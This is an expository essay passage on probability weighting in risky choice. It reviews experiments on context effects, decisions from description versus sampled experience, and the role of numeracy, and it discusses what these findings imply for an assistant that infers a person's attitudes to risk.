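Their theory allows the slopes to differ. In their bounded log-odds model, each person maps a chosen range of log odds onto an internal scale of fixed length. A narrower range makes nearby probabilities easier to tell apart, but the scale cuts off anything more extreme. The person then shifts the result towards an anchor, as in the example above, moving it further where the noise is greater. The fitted range ran from about 16% to 80% for dots and from 35% to 85% for gambles. In simulations, a typical participant's range transmitted within 3% of the maximum possible information, while a range of 1% to 99% fell 12% to 17% short. The model also outperformed 11 variants that each changed at least one of its assumptions.

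This flexibility allows other explanations. Both tasks used the same 11 probabilities, so something other than their range must have made the curves differ. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that people represent large payoffs less precisely and compensate by giving more of the scale to high probabilities. A preference for long shots, which would affect prices for gambles but not judgments of dots, could also explain the difference.

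The source of the noise is also unclear. Nobody can read the exact share of black dots off a display of 400, but a gamble's probability is printed on the screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there seems to be no uncertainty about it. They infer the noise from the choices, which look as if people had estimated each probability from a sample. On this view, the noise enters when a person turns "5%" into a sense of how likely the prize is, so it is a source of probability insensitivity, not belief error. But someone who understands 5% perfectly and likes long shots could make the same choices. Independent evidence of noise would help, and some experimenters look for it by asking people how sure they are of the prices they put on gambles.

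### Changing the context

Researchers can also try to move the curve by changing something that shouldn't affect a considered attitude. The eye adjusts its limited range to the surrounding light, so a lit sign that dazzles at night looks dim by day. Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, use this comparison to explain why judgments of frequency might adapt too. Causes of death, for instance, differ in frequency by six orders of magnitude, which is a lot for the mind to cover with equal precision.

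Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin based a theory of the weighting function on this kind of adaptation, which neuroscientists call efficient coding. In their theory, people perceive most precisely the probabilities they expect to encounter most often. Frydman and Jin ran experiments that varied which probabilities people encountered. People adjusted their prices for lotteries more in response to changes in probability within the range they had encountered more often. A person's apparent attitude to risk therefore depended partly on which other lotteries they had recently seen.

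Frydman and Jin derive the inverse-S curve from a different expectation than the example above, in which the person expected middling odds and moved her estimates towards them. In their account, she mostly expects odds near 0 or 100% and perceives those more precisely than middling odds. Tong and colleagues estimated people's priors and their precision independently, using several datasets. Strict efficient coding requires precision to be highest where the prior is highest, but they found that it was not always. They also report that people adapted when the values they saw clustered around two points. Their model could reproduce this adaptation, but the bounded log-odds model could not.

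Zhang and colleagues compared 12 published studies of gambles and found a related pattern. The more widely a study's probabilities were spread, the flatter its estimated curve tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). The studies surely also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the range.

The ends of the scale may themselves distort estimates. A noisy reading of a 2% chance can be far too high but not far too low, so errors near 0% push estimates up and errors near 100% push them down. If this bends the curve, adding a boundary in the middle should bend it twice, once in each half. Bedi (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, added a boundary at 50% and found this double curve, and the same people's valuations of lotteries shifted by about 15%. Tong and colleagues object that if precision is the same all along the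 scale, boundary effects should be largest at 0% and 100%, where most weighting functions have no distortion. That objection depends on how people treat chances very close to the ends, where the curve Kahneman and Tversky drew in 1979 jumped.

In monkeys, the order of choices can reverse the bend of the probability weighting curve. *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys* (2019) describes two animals choosing between gambles and safe amounts of liquid. When the experimenters mixed the choices, the monkeys valued low-probability gambles at more than their average payoff. With repeated sequences, the monkeys did this for high-probability gambles instead, and the fitted curve inverted.

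The way an experimenter writes a probability can also matter. Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, argue that the curve arises because people sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening", and react strongly to any change that crosses from one category to the next. On their account, percentages add further boundaries where the first digit changes, so there is one between 18% and 22% but not between 12% and 16%.

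To look for these boundaries, they used pairs of gambles like the following:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Within the teens | 16% chance of $5 | 12% chance of $5 and 1% chance of $20 |
| Across 20% | 22% chance of $5 | 18% chance of $5 and 1% chance of $20 |

The two options in each pair have the same average payoff, and the safer one always adds four percentage points to the chance of $5. If those four points feel larger when they cross 20%, more people should choose the safer option in the second pair. Schley and colleagues report this extra sensitivity in preregistered experiments, including one with real payments, and also find it in Wu and Gonzalez's 1996 data. From a further experiment that used words instead of numbers, they conclude that people draw the boundaries differently for verbal descriptions of chance.

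It is hard to see how anyone could endorse a special concern for 20%. If people counted in twelves, they would write the same chances differently and the boundaries would move. The boundaries at 0 and 100% are easier to defend, and most of the bend in the inverse-S curve lies near them. An error at 20% therefore doesn't show that the rest of the curve is an error.

### What follows when the curve moves

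These experiments assume that a person's attitude to risk, r, is the same in contexts A and B. In the earlier notation, her weights in the two contexts are r(s_A(p)) and r(s_B(p)). If the assumption holds, any difference between the two curves must come from how she perceives the odds. She must then be misperceiving them in at least one context, though the experiments can't show which.

It also can't explain the part of the curve that stays the same when the context changes. If a change of context moved her $13 price for the 5% gamble by 15%, that would be about $2. Her price is $8 above the average payoff, so $6 or more would still need explaining, either by her attitude or by a misperception common to both contexts. A curve that didn't move wouldn't establish an attitude either, because an hour in a laboratory may do little to change a prior she has built up over a lifetime.

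Someone who attributes the curve to attitudes to risk can reject the assumption that those attitudes stay the same across contexts. Many psychologists think that people seldom have a ready price for a gamble and work one out when asked, using whatever the situation brings to mind. A new context could then change the attitude of someone who perceives the odds perfectly, so the shift would not be evidence about perception.

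The reply is fair for prices, but it doesn't apply to judgments about dots. Zhang and Maloney found in 2012 that the same people's distortions in judgments of frequency and confidence changed between conditions, even when the conditions alternated at random. Those judgments don't involve preferences, so perception must change with context at least some of the time. When prices for gambles change in a similar way, a change in perception is the simpler explanation, although attitudes may be changing too.

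Even if attitudes do change, a price she made up on the spot and would not have given an hour later is a poor guide for an assistant. She might well settle on paying $13 after reflection, but the fact that she paid it once in a particular setting is little evidence that she would.

### When correcting the odds backfires

Zhang and colleagues call the distortion a form of bounded rationality, because people come close to doing the best they can with noisy perception. Software that can calculate with 5% directly has no such noise, which seems to favor using the true odds. However, Herold and Netzer (2023) argue in *Second-best probability weighting* that the distortion may compensate for a bias in how people value payoffs, and that correcting one without the other can make choices worse.

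Herold and Netzer consider gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss, and ask which ones a person should accept if her aim is the highest average payoff. Like people in prospect theory, she responds less and less to each extra dollar gained or lost. When a gamble is close to fair, the unlikely outcome has to be the large one, and she undervalues large amounts. Giving extra weight to small probabilities makes up for this. They prove that, without loss aversion, the best weighting for such a person always overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

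The compensation is perfect in a simple case. Suppose she values gains and losses by their square roots and is offered a 5% chance of gaining $2,000 against a 95% chance of losing $100. The gamble is worth $5 on average. With accurate odds, she compares 0.05 × √2,000, about 2.2, with 0.95 × √100, which is 9.5, and declines. If she instead acts on the square root of the true odds, she treats the 5% chance as about 19%, so the comparison becomes 8.3 against 8.1 and she accepts. With this weighting, she accepts every gamble with a positive average payoff and declines every gamble with a negative one. If an adviser then teaches her to judge the odds accurately but changes nothing else, she will want a prize of more than $36,000 before she risks $100 on a 5% chance of winning, although the fair prize is $1,900.

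Herold and Netzer direct this argument against proposals such as the 2003 suggestion by Camerer and his co-authors that pictures and comparisons could help people grasp low probabilities. How much it weakens such proposals depends on how strongly people undervalue large amounts. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that subjective value grows as the amount raised to the power 0.88, which is much closer to a straight line than a square root is. To offset that curvature, a person would need to treat 5% as only about 7%, so most of the increase from 5% to 13% would remain unexplained.

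Herold and Netzer also treat her valuation of money as a bias, because they measure success by average payoff, which stands for biological fitness in their evolutionary setting. But a person may have good reasons to care less about her second thousand dollars than her first. If she does, the assistant should keep her valuation of money and correct only her perception of the odds, even though she will then turn down gambles that would make her richer on average. If she cares only about average winnings, it should correct both.

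## Stated odds and sampled odds

People who get little from reading a probability may understand it better after seeing how often the event happens. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a vaccine. The parent has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the figure too, but she has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. Experience like hers should calm the parent if he worries because "one in 14,000" means little to him, but it should make no difference if he understands the figure and thinks that even so small a chance deserves a lot of weight.

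Experiments that compare stated odds with sampled odds rely on the same reasoning, and they might show how much of the inverse-S curve comes from people poorly understanding written numbers. But a doctor who had never read the figure might be calm only because she had treated too few children to have seen a rare reaction. Her experience would then have given her a false belief about the risk, and her calm would not show how well the parent understands his number.

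### Two unlabelled buttons

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles, for points worth two cents each. In one problem, a student could take 3 points for sure or a 10% chance of 32 points, which pays 3.2 on average. Half the students read this description on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click on one button showed a 3, and each click on the other showed a 0 or, about one time in ten, a 32. The students could click for free, as often as they liked and in any order, before choosing one button for a single draw that counted.

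In each group, 25 students received each problem. Twelve of the 25 who read the odds (the readers) chose the long shot, compared with five of the 25 who clicked (the samplers).

The common ratio effect also reversed. When offered 3 points for sure or an 80% chance of 4, 36% of readers took the gamble. When the probabilities dropped to 25% and 20%, 64% of readers chose the larger prize. Among samplers, the share choosing the larger prize fell from 88% to 44%. Over all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if readers overweighted rare events and samplers underweighted them. Psychologists call the difference between choices from stated and sampled odds the description-experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that explaining risky choice requires two theories, one for each way of learning the odds.

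An assistant that took both sets of choices at face value would conclude that people like long shots they have read about and dislike ones they have tried.

### What small samples hide

The typical sampler made 15 draws per problem, about seven on each button. The chance of never seeing a 5% event in seven draws is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. In the problem with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. As far as they could tell, that button always gave zero, so they had no reason to prefer it to a sure 3.

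People who draw more times are still more likely to see too few rare events than too many. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. They see two prizes on average, but about 392 see one or none, and about 323 see three or more. In the Technion experiment, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was a gain, 23% of these students' choices were for the option that offered it, compared with 58% among students who had seen it at least as often as its probability implied.

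Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, obtained the raw data and checked each choice against prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. Predictions based on the true odds matched only 27% of the samplers' choices, while predictions based on the proportions each student had drawn matched 69%, compared with 63% for readers.

| Choice, in points | Readers choosing the first option | Samplers choosing the first option | Samplers' choices that fit prospect theory, given the odds they saw |
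|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% | 76% |
| Sure loss of 3, or 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% | 68% |
| Sure loss of 3, or 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% | 52% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% | 84% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% | 76% |

Fox and Hadar concluded that samplers weighted probabilities much as readers do, and that the call for a second theory was premature. The high match rates are weaker evidence of similar weighting than they look. In the fifth problem, 21 of the 25 samplers chose as prospect theory predicts, but at least 17 of those 21 had drawn only zeros from the long-shot button and took the 3 points. Any theory on which people prefer more money to less also predicts that choice. The reanalysis is strong evidence that missing information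 produced most of the gap, but much weaker evidence about how samplers weighted the odds they had seen.

To find out whether people also misjudge what they have seen, Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed proportions closely, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of six percentage points. Most of the gap is therefore belief error, which arose because the students accurately judged samples that didn't match the true odds. Telling the samplers the true odds would correct this error, but many of the readers chose long shots even though they already had the true odds.

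### What is left when the samples are larger

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear once people have seen enough, which suggests that small samples don't cause all of it. When people could stop sampling whenever they liked, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points if measured by choices that favoured or avoided the rare event, and 13.4 points if measured by choices that fit prospect theory. Both figures are far below the 36 points of the original experiment. In 36% of the trials with free sampling, people failed to see at least one possible outcome.

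The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it almost vanished on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. This may be partly because two risky options often both contain an unlikely prize, and the first measure counts only the rarer one.

Another possible explanation was that people forget their earlier draws. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. If recent draws count for more, rare events will lose influence even in large samples, because they are seldom among the latest draws. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only where people decided for themselves when to stop. People may stop once a few draws have convinced them, in which case the last draws would predict the choice even if they remembered the earlier ones.

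Samplers also remain unsure of the odds however carefully they count. Someone who has clicked a button seven times and seen seven 3s cannot know that it always pays 3, because a button that paid nothing 5% of the time would produce the same run about 70% of the time. She therefore can't give certainty the extra weight that the inverse-S curve implies, as someone who is told that the 3 is certain can. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, attribute much of the gap to this difference in what people know to be possible or certain. Many people also dislike betting on unknown odds. This attitude, called ambiguity aversion, can lower the price they put on a sampled gamble even if their attitude to known odds hasn't changed.

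Averaging across people can also create a gap between groups when everyone weights probabilities in the same way. Suppose everyone follows the 1992 curve and draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, and that half see no prize and half see one. They take the chance to be 0% or 20%, which the curve gives weights of 0 and about 0.26, for an average of 0.13. The same people would give a stated 10% a weight of about 0.19. A researcher who looked only at the group's average would wrongly conclude that sampling had flattened the curve.

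### Emptying the urn

Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, designed an experiment to remove all of these complications. Each urn held 20 virtual balls, each marked with a sum of money. Readers saw a description of the contents. Samplers were told only that there were 20 balls, and had to draw every ball from both urns, without replacement, before choosing. Each amount stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. By the end, a sampler had seen a 5% prize exactly once in 20 draws and knew that she had seen every ball, so she had the same information as a reader. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had already used complete sampling, but according to Aydogan and Gao, the earlier results showed only how much weight samplers gave rare outcomes relative to readers, not whether either group gave them too much or too little.

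To answer that question, Aydogan and Gao first had to measure how each student valued money. Otherwise, a student who turned down a long shot might have underweighted the chance, or might just have cared less about each extra euro. They began with a gamble that paid €24 with a 33% chance and €17 otherwise. They lowered the €17 to €9 and looked for the amount x₁ that would have to replace the €24 to make up for the loss. Then they started from x₁ and repeated the step to find x₂, and so on up to x₅. At each step, rank-dependent utility implies

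w(0.33) × [u(xᵢ₊₁) − u(xᵢ)] = (1 − w(0.33)) × [u(17) − u(9)]

Only the bracket on the left can change from one step to the next, so every step must add the same amount of utility. This holds whatever weight the student gives to 33%, so the researchers could measure her utility before they knew her weighting function. For the typical student, utility was almost exactly linear.

They then offered each student seven gambles that paid x₅ with a given probability and x₁ otherwise. The alternative to each was a sure amount that she would have valued equally if she had weighted probabilities accurately. For a student with linear utility and the median amounts, x₁ was €58 and x₅ was €160, so the first choice would be between €63 for sure and a 5% chance of €160 with €58 otherwise. Taking the gamble would mean that she gave the 5% chance a weight above 5%, and taking the sure €63 would mean that she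 gave it a lower weight.

The 45 readers showed the familiar pattern. They tended to overweight 5%, and most clearly underweighted 80%, 90% and 95%. The 43 samplers showed no significant bias at 5%, 10%, 90% or 95%, but they still underweighted 20% and 80%. In both groups, about 84% of students underweighted a 50% chance. Sampling therefore didn't reverse the inverse-S curve, although the Technion results had seemed to suggest it did.

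The evidence that sampling straightened the curve is weaker. Across all seven probabilities together, samplers gave rare outcomes significantly less extra weight than readers did. But 42% of samplers had an inverse-S curve compared with 51% of readers, a difference that could easily be chance. Using Gonzalez and Wu's two-parameter curve, Aydogan and Gao estimated a γ of 0.43 for readers and 0.61 for samplers, where 1 would mean full sensitivity to changes in probability. The 95% interval for the difference (samplers minus readers) ran from −0.16 to 0.52, so it included zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?* (Aydogan and Gao, 2016), reported "a clear de-biasing effect of sampling experience", but the published article calls the difference in γ suggestive.

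Careless answers could also produce some of this result. The sure amount was always one that someone who weighted probabilities accurately would value as much as the gamble, so a student who lost track of the balls and picked at random would look, on average, unbiased. Samplers had more opportunity to lose track, and their notes ranged from complete lists of draws to nothing. Nearly all of them gave the same answer about even chances, which shows that they weren't answering at random in general. But they could still have miscounted a prize that appeared once among 40 draws from two urns.

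### Other measurements of the sampled curve

Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 with a method halfway between the two formats. They told people which outcomes were possible and let them learn the probabilities by sampling. As Aydogan and Gao summarise the results, people still overweighted small probabilities, but by less than with stated odds. They were also generally more pessimistic about sampled gambles, which Aydogan and Gao attribute to ambiguity aversion. People in that experiment never learned the exact odds, so their lower prices could reflect a dislike of unknown odds as well as a more accurate sense of the probabilities. Drawing every ball rules out the dislike of unknown odds, and in Aydogan and Gao's experiment general pessimism was about the same in both groups.

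In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, ambiguity aversion, the way the odds are presented, and memory. They compared choices directly, without assuming a theory of how people weight probabilities, and found a gap of about the usual size. Only unrepresentative samples had a significant effect in isolation. When they fitted a model of choice to the same data, they found signs of a smaller gap that persisted when both groups had the same information. They also found that people generally overweighted rare events after sampling them.

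Their direct comparison therefore supports Fox and Hadar, though the model allows for the small effect that Aydogan and Gao report. Neither result supports the idea that experience makes people underweight rare events they have properly observed. But the 2016 version of Aydogan and Gao's paper lists studies that did find underweighting after sampling, as well as one that found accurate weighting and two that found a stronger inverse-S curve than with stated odds.

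Those last two studies, by Glöckner and colleagues (2016) and Kellen and colleagues (2016), supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options that Wulff and colleagues examined. Wulff and colleagues found signs that sampling changes how people weight probabilities, but only in choices between a risky and a safe option, the kind that Aydogan and Gao used. This is a problem for the idea that sampling simply improves understanding, because a better grasp of 5% ought to help with both kinds of choice. One reply is that people in the two 2016 studies were still unsure of the odds. Uncertainty about probabilities is known to make people less sensitive to them, which could have hidden any improvement in understanding.

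### Feedback on stated gambles

Experience can also be added to stated odds instead of replacing them. In *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, Goyal and Miyapuram (2019) asked 24 Indian university students to choose between sure amounts and gambles taken from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, with the sums in rupees. The computer raised or lowered the sure amount after each choice until it found the amount the student valued as much as the gamble. A separate group of 24 did the same, but after every choice they saw for half a second what they had won or lost. Both groups could read the exact odds throughout.

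Without feedback, the students' curve for gains had the usual shape, with a γ of 0.35. With feedback, γ rose to 2.04, so the curve bent the other way. By these estimates, students treated a 5% chance of a gain as about 14% without feedback and about 0.2% with it. If feedback had only helped them understand 5% better, they would have treated it as close to 5%.

For losses, feedback mainly lowered the whole curve. The first group treated an even chance of a loss as about 46% and the second as about 26%, so feedback moved people further from the true odds. In contrast, van de Kuilen and Wakker found that people who made repeated choices with immediate feedback moved closer to expected utility, so feedback doesn't always push people past the correct odds.

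The way the computer searched for prices may help to explain the difference. A student who takes a gamble with a 5% chance of a prize nearly always sees that she has won nothing. If she then starts taking the sure amount instead, the computer lowers it each time. A few disappointments could therefore produce a very low price even if her understanding of 5% hasn't changed. Goyal and Miyapuram suggest that emotions aroused by feedback may be responsible. The two groups of students were also recruited separately rather than assigned at random, which makes the comparison less secure.

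### What a flatter curve would show

If Aydogan and Gao's estimates are right, a reader with linear utility and her group's average parameters would pay about $10 for a 5% chance of $100, $29 for a 50% chance and $59 for a 95% chance. A sampler with her group's parameters would pay about $5, $25 and $67. As with changes of context, the difference between the two sets of prices can be attributed to perception only if attitudes stayed the same. If they did, and if sampling also brought perceived odds closer to the truth, the difference measures insensitivity to stated numbers. Any bend in the weighting that remains after sampling may be endorsed risk weighting.

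On these figures, insensitivity would account for all of the extra $5 that the reader offers for the long shot, but for only $8 of the $36 by which she undervalues the 95% chance and none of the $21 by which she undervalues the even chance. The remaining curve lies below the diagonal almost everywhere, so a person with that curve looks more like Buchak's cautious person than like a buyer of lottery tickets. An assistant that relied on these averages would stop overpaying for long shots but would still avoid risk at middling and high probabilities. The intervals around the estimates are wide, though, so it is partly luck that insensitivity accounts for the whole $5.

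Some of the remaining caution may be misperception. The cautious person with r(p) = p² would pay $90 for a 95% chance of $100, but the average sampler would pay only $67. Few people could easily defend a $33 discount for a 5% risk of missing out. We also shouldn't expect sampling to remove all insensitivity. If perception is noisy, as the bounded log-odds model assumes, people will distort frequencies they have watched as well as percentages they have read. Fox and Hadar's students judged their samples to within six percentage points, which is a small error for a 50% chance but larger than a 5% chance itself.

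The assumption about attitude is harder to check. Drawing 19 low balls and one high one takes much longer than reading "5%", and most of the draws are mildly disappointing. Someone who samples might offer less for the long shot because she understands it better, or because the tedium has put her off. Reading may also affect attitude, since a description mentions the large prize from the start and lets the reader imagine winning it. If so, readers offer more because they are hopeful, and sampling reduces that hope without correcting any mistake.

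Improved understanding should raise γ, while a gloomier mood should lower δ, the height of the curve. In Aydogan and Gao's experiment, γ rose by 0.18 and δ fell by 0.08, which fits improved understanding more than gloom, though neither change is statistically secure. In the feedback experiment, the main change for losses was in δ, so feedback may well have changed how people felt about gambles. But a change in attitude can also raise γ, for example when a person comes to care less about having "some chance".

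Aydogan and Gao also compared two groups of different people, so their result doesn't show how much of any one student's price reflects her attitude to risk and how much reflects misperceived probability. To separate the two for its user, an assistant would have to observe her choices with both stated and sampled odds. A reward-inference algorithm could then estimate each part, but only by assuming that her attitude stayed the same while she clicked.

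## Numeracy and the shape of the curve

Some people handle written odds more easily than others, so researchers can look for misperception without changing how anyone learns the odds. They measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, and compare the choices of high and low scorers. The inverse-S curve should straighten as numeracy rises if it comes from a poor grasp of numbers, but should change little if it reflects an attitude to risk.

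The first account predicts that Gonzalez and Wu's γ, which controls the curvature, rises towards 1, but it doesn't predict any change in their δ, which controls the height of the curve. If γ rose to 1 and δ stayed the same, the person who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100 and $79 for a 95% chance would pay about $4 and $94.

### Prices for gambles

Experiments in which people put a value on gambles broadly support the prediction. At Wesleyan University, Andrea Patalano, Hilary Barth and two former students found that people with higher numeracy scores showed less distortion of both probabilities and sums of money, as Wills (2016) reports in *Barth, Patalano Co-Author Paper on How Numeracy Affects Risky Decision Making*. Less distortion usually means a higher γ, although a curve far above or below the diagonal is also distorted.

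The Wesleyan psychologists also measured how well people could tell sets of different sizes apart at a glance, and found no evidence that this skill was related to the shape of their curves. If noisy perception of quantity bends the curve, people who perceive quantity more precisely should have straighter curves. The result suggests a difficulty with written numbers in particular. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding of no positive correlation between the slopes of people's curves for dots and for gambles.

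In a 2015 pricing experiment, researchers presented chances in different formats, including frequencies out of 100 and out of 10,000. The format changed how people responded to both probability and money, and its effect depended on their numeracy. A considered taste for long shots shouldn't depend on the denominator, so the part of the curve that changed with the format is hard to call an attitude to risk.

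Weak numeracy can also affect how people value money. Schley and Peters (2014), in *Assessing "Economic Value"*, tested whether people's valuations of sums like $40 and $100 depend on how accurately they sense the size of a written number. They had people mark numbers such as 230 and 780 on a line from 0 to 1,000. Inaccuracy in this sense of size helped explain the link between numeracy and valuations, both with and without risk. A person may therefore seem to care less about her second $50 than her first only because "$100" doesn't feel like twice "$50". An assistant that corrected only her sense of the odds would then leave this misperception in place.

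### Choices between gambles

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 evidence came from choices, and in choices the link with numeracy is reversed. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, gave the 1979 problems to about 1,800 people. In the main study, 346 Americans recruited online answered all 16 problems and another 1,287 answered one each. The participants also took a four-question numeracy test. The problems make up nine paradoxes, patterns of choice that expected utility theory rules out.

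One of these is the common ratio effect. In 1979, 20% of people chose an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and in a second problem 65% chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Millroth and his co-authors found the following shares:

| Correct answers on the numeracy test | Chose 80% chance of $4,000 over sure $3,000 | Chose 20% chance of $4,000 over 25% chance of $3,000 | Individuals who switched between the problems |
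|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 32% | 27% |
| 1 | 15% | 51% | 41% |
| 2 | 15% | 48% | 44% |
| 3 | 23% | 58% | 44% |
| 4 | 0% | 64% | 75% |

A person with a straight weighting curve would never switch, no matter how she values money. By that standard, the people who got every numeracy question wrong had the straightest curves.

The 75% in the last row comes from only eight people. The share of switchers hardly changes between one and three correct answers, so the reliable difference is between people who got nothing right and everyone else. The overall pattern also appears in other pairs. The 1979 problems include four pairs in which many people change sides when a sure or likely prize becomes an unlikely one. Kahneman and Tversky called these changes certainty effects. Switching rose significantly with numeracy in all four pairs.

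The isolation effect, in which people ignore a stage that two gambles share, was also stronger among people who answered more numeracy questions correctly. In the two-stage problem, a person has a 75% chance of going home with nothing, but must decide in advance whether she would take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000 if she got through. Her overall chances are the same as in the one-stage problem, which offers a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Among people with no correct answers, 26% chose the $4,000 gamble in the two-stage problem and 32% in the one-stage problem, so the description made little difference to them. Among people with four correct answers, the shares were 20% and 64%.

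Millroth and colleagues state in their abstract that the certainty and isolation effects replicated only at high numeracy. This claim is too strong for the certainty effects, because the majority choice already reversed in two of the four pairs among people with one correct answer. It fits the isolation effect better, because there the majority choice clearly reversed only among people with three or four correct answers.

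### Consistent choices without understanding

Millroth and colleagues suspect that the less numerate avoided the paradoxes by ignoring much of the information. Someone who finds the numbers hard to combine can reject the option with the worst possible outcome or, if both options share that outcome, the one more likely to produce it. In the first problem, she would take the sure $3,000, because the gamble might pay nothing. In the second, she would take the 25% chance of $3,000, because it has a 75% chance of paying nothing, compared with 80% for the other gamble. Her choices are consistent, but she would make the same ones if the larger prize were $4 million.

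In all 16 problems, the rule picks the option that most of the least numerate group chose. But it describes individuals only roughly. Offered a 0.1% chance of $6,000 or a 0.2% chance of $3,000, 47% of that group chose the chance at the larger prize, contrary to the rule.

Careless answering is a less likely explanation. People who pick at random choose each option about half the time, but the least numerate group clearly favored one option in 13 of the problems. They also took about as long to answer as the others. Another 199 people answered the problems with the two options in either order, and their choices depended on the gambles rather than their positions on the screen.

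Considered caution is a better alternative explanation. Buchak's cautious person, with r(p) = p² and linear utility, values the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,560, so she takes the sure $3,000. In the second problem, she values the gambles on $4,000 and $3,000 at $160 and about $188, so she takes the $3,000 gamble. She would make the same choice as most of the least numerate group in each of the 13 problems that consist of gambles for money. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether someone has thought about risk and decided to be careful or is avoiding a calculation.

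The prices a person puts on gambles might distinguish a considered attitude to risk from misperceived probability. Buchak's cautious person would pay 25 cents for a 5% chance of $100, whereas the pricing studies suggest that less numerate people tend to overpay for long shots. The pricing and choice results are compatible because pricing a gamble requires combining a probability and a prize into one figure, so a weak grasp of the probability affects the price. Someone choosing between two gambles can compare the chances and the prizes separately. A person with the 1992 curve would put a higher price on a 20% chance of $4,000 than on a 25% chance of $3,000. But if she chose by trying to avoid winning nothing, she would take the 25% chance.

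An assistant that learned from this person's prices would think she liked long shots, while one that learned from her choices would think she was cautious. In Gonzalez and Wu's terms, her prices suggest a low γ and her choices a low δ. Neither inference is safe. An assistant also can't judge how well she understands the odds from the fact that she doesn't show the common ratio effect.

### Why would numerate people switch?

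The choices of numerate participants are harder to explain if the curve comes from poor understanding. They could work out that the $4,000 gamble has the higher average payoff in both problems, $3,200 against $3,000 and $800 against $750. Yet few participants at any level of numeracy chose it both times. The numerate participants who switched may have a considered attachment to certainty, in which case misperception doesn't explain their choices. Or they may be using a shortcut slightly more elaborate than the one less numerate participants use.

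One candidate is the priority heuristic, which Traczyk, Sobkow and colleagues (2018) tested in *Numerate decision makers don't use more effortful strategies unless it pays*. A person who follows it first compares the smallest prizes and, if one is clearly better, takes that option. If they are equal, she compares the chances of getting the smallest prize. If those chances differ by no more than ten percentage points, she goes by the largest prize. In the first common ratio problem, she takes the sure $3,000 because the gamble could pay nothing. In the second, the chances of getting nothing are 75% and 80%, so she takes the $4,000 gamble. The rule also produces a switch in the other three certainty pairs, without any weighting of probabilities.

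Traczyk and his co-authors gave 139 volunteers in Poland 24 choices in which this rule always disagreed with average payoffs. In half of the choices, one gamble's average payoff was five to six times the other's, and people who scored higher on the same four-question test took the better gamble more often (a correlation of 0.30). In the other half, the average payoffs were within about 6% of each other, and numeracy was unrelated to taking the better gamble (−0.09). The common ratio problems resemble the second kind, since their average payoffs differ by about 7%.

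The researchers conclude that numerate people save their effort for decisions that matter. This is doubtful, because more numerate people in their study took longer over both kinds of choice. Whatever the reason, numerate people didn't consistently choose by average payoff, so a curve fitted to their choices would partly depend on which gambles the experimenter offered.

Nobody knows whether the numerate people in the 2019 study used the priority heuristic. Their choices were hypothetical, and they received the same small fee whatever they chose. Real sums of $3,000 might have led some of them to calculate and made others more cautious, so the shares in the table may not match what they would do with their own money.

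### Training numeracy

All these comparisons are between different people, and numerate people differ from others in more than numeracy. In Traczyk's sample, numeracy scores correlated at 0.53 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. To find out whether numeracy itself changes a person's curve, a researcher would have to raise numeracy in a randomly chosen group of people.

Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, tried to do this online. They randomly assigned people to practise either estimating sums or differences, using dots or numerals, or remembering sequences of squares. Each person did six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. The analysis covered 321 people, 259 of whom had practised estimating and 62 remembering.

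The training slightly improved scores on a test of seven word problems, such as how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The estimators averaged about 3.9 correct answers and the others 3.4. The training made no difference to scores on an arithmetic test, and it did not improve people's placement of numbers on a line, the skill that Schley and Peters connected with how people value money.

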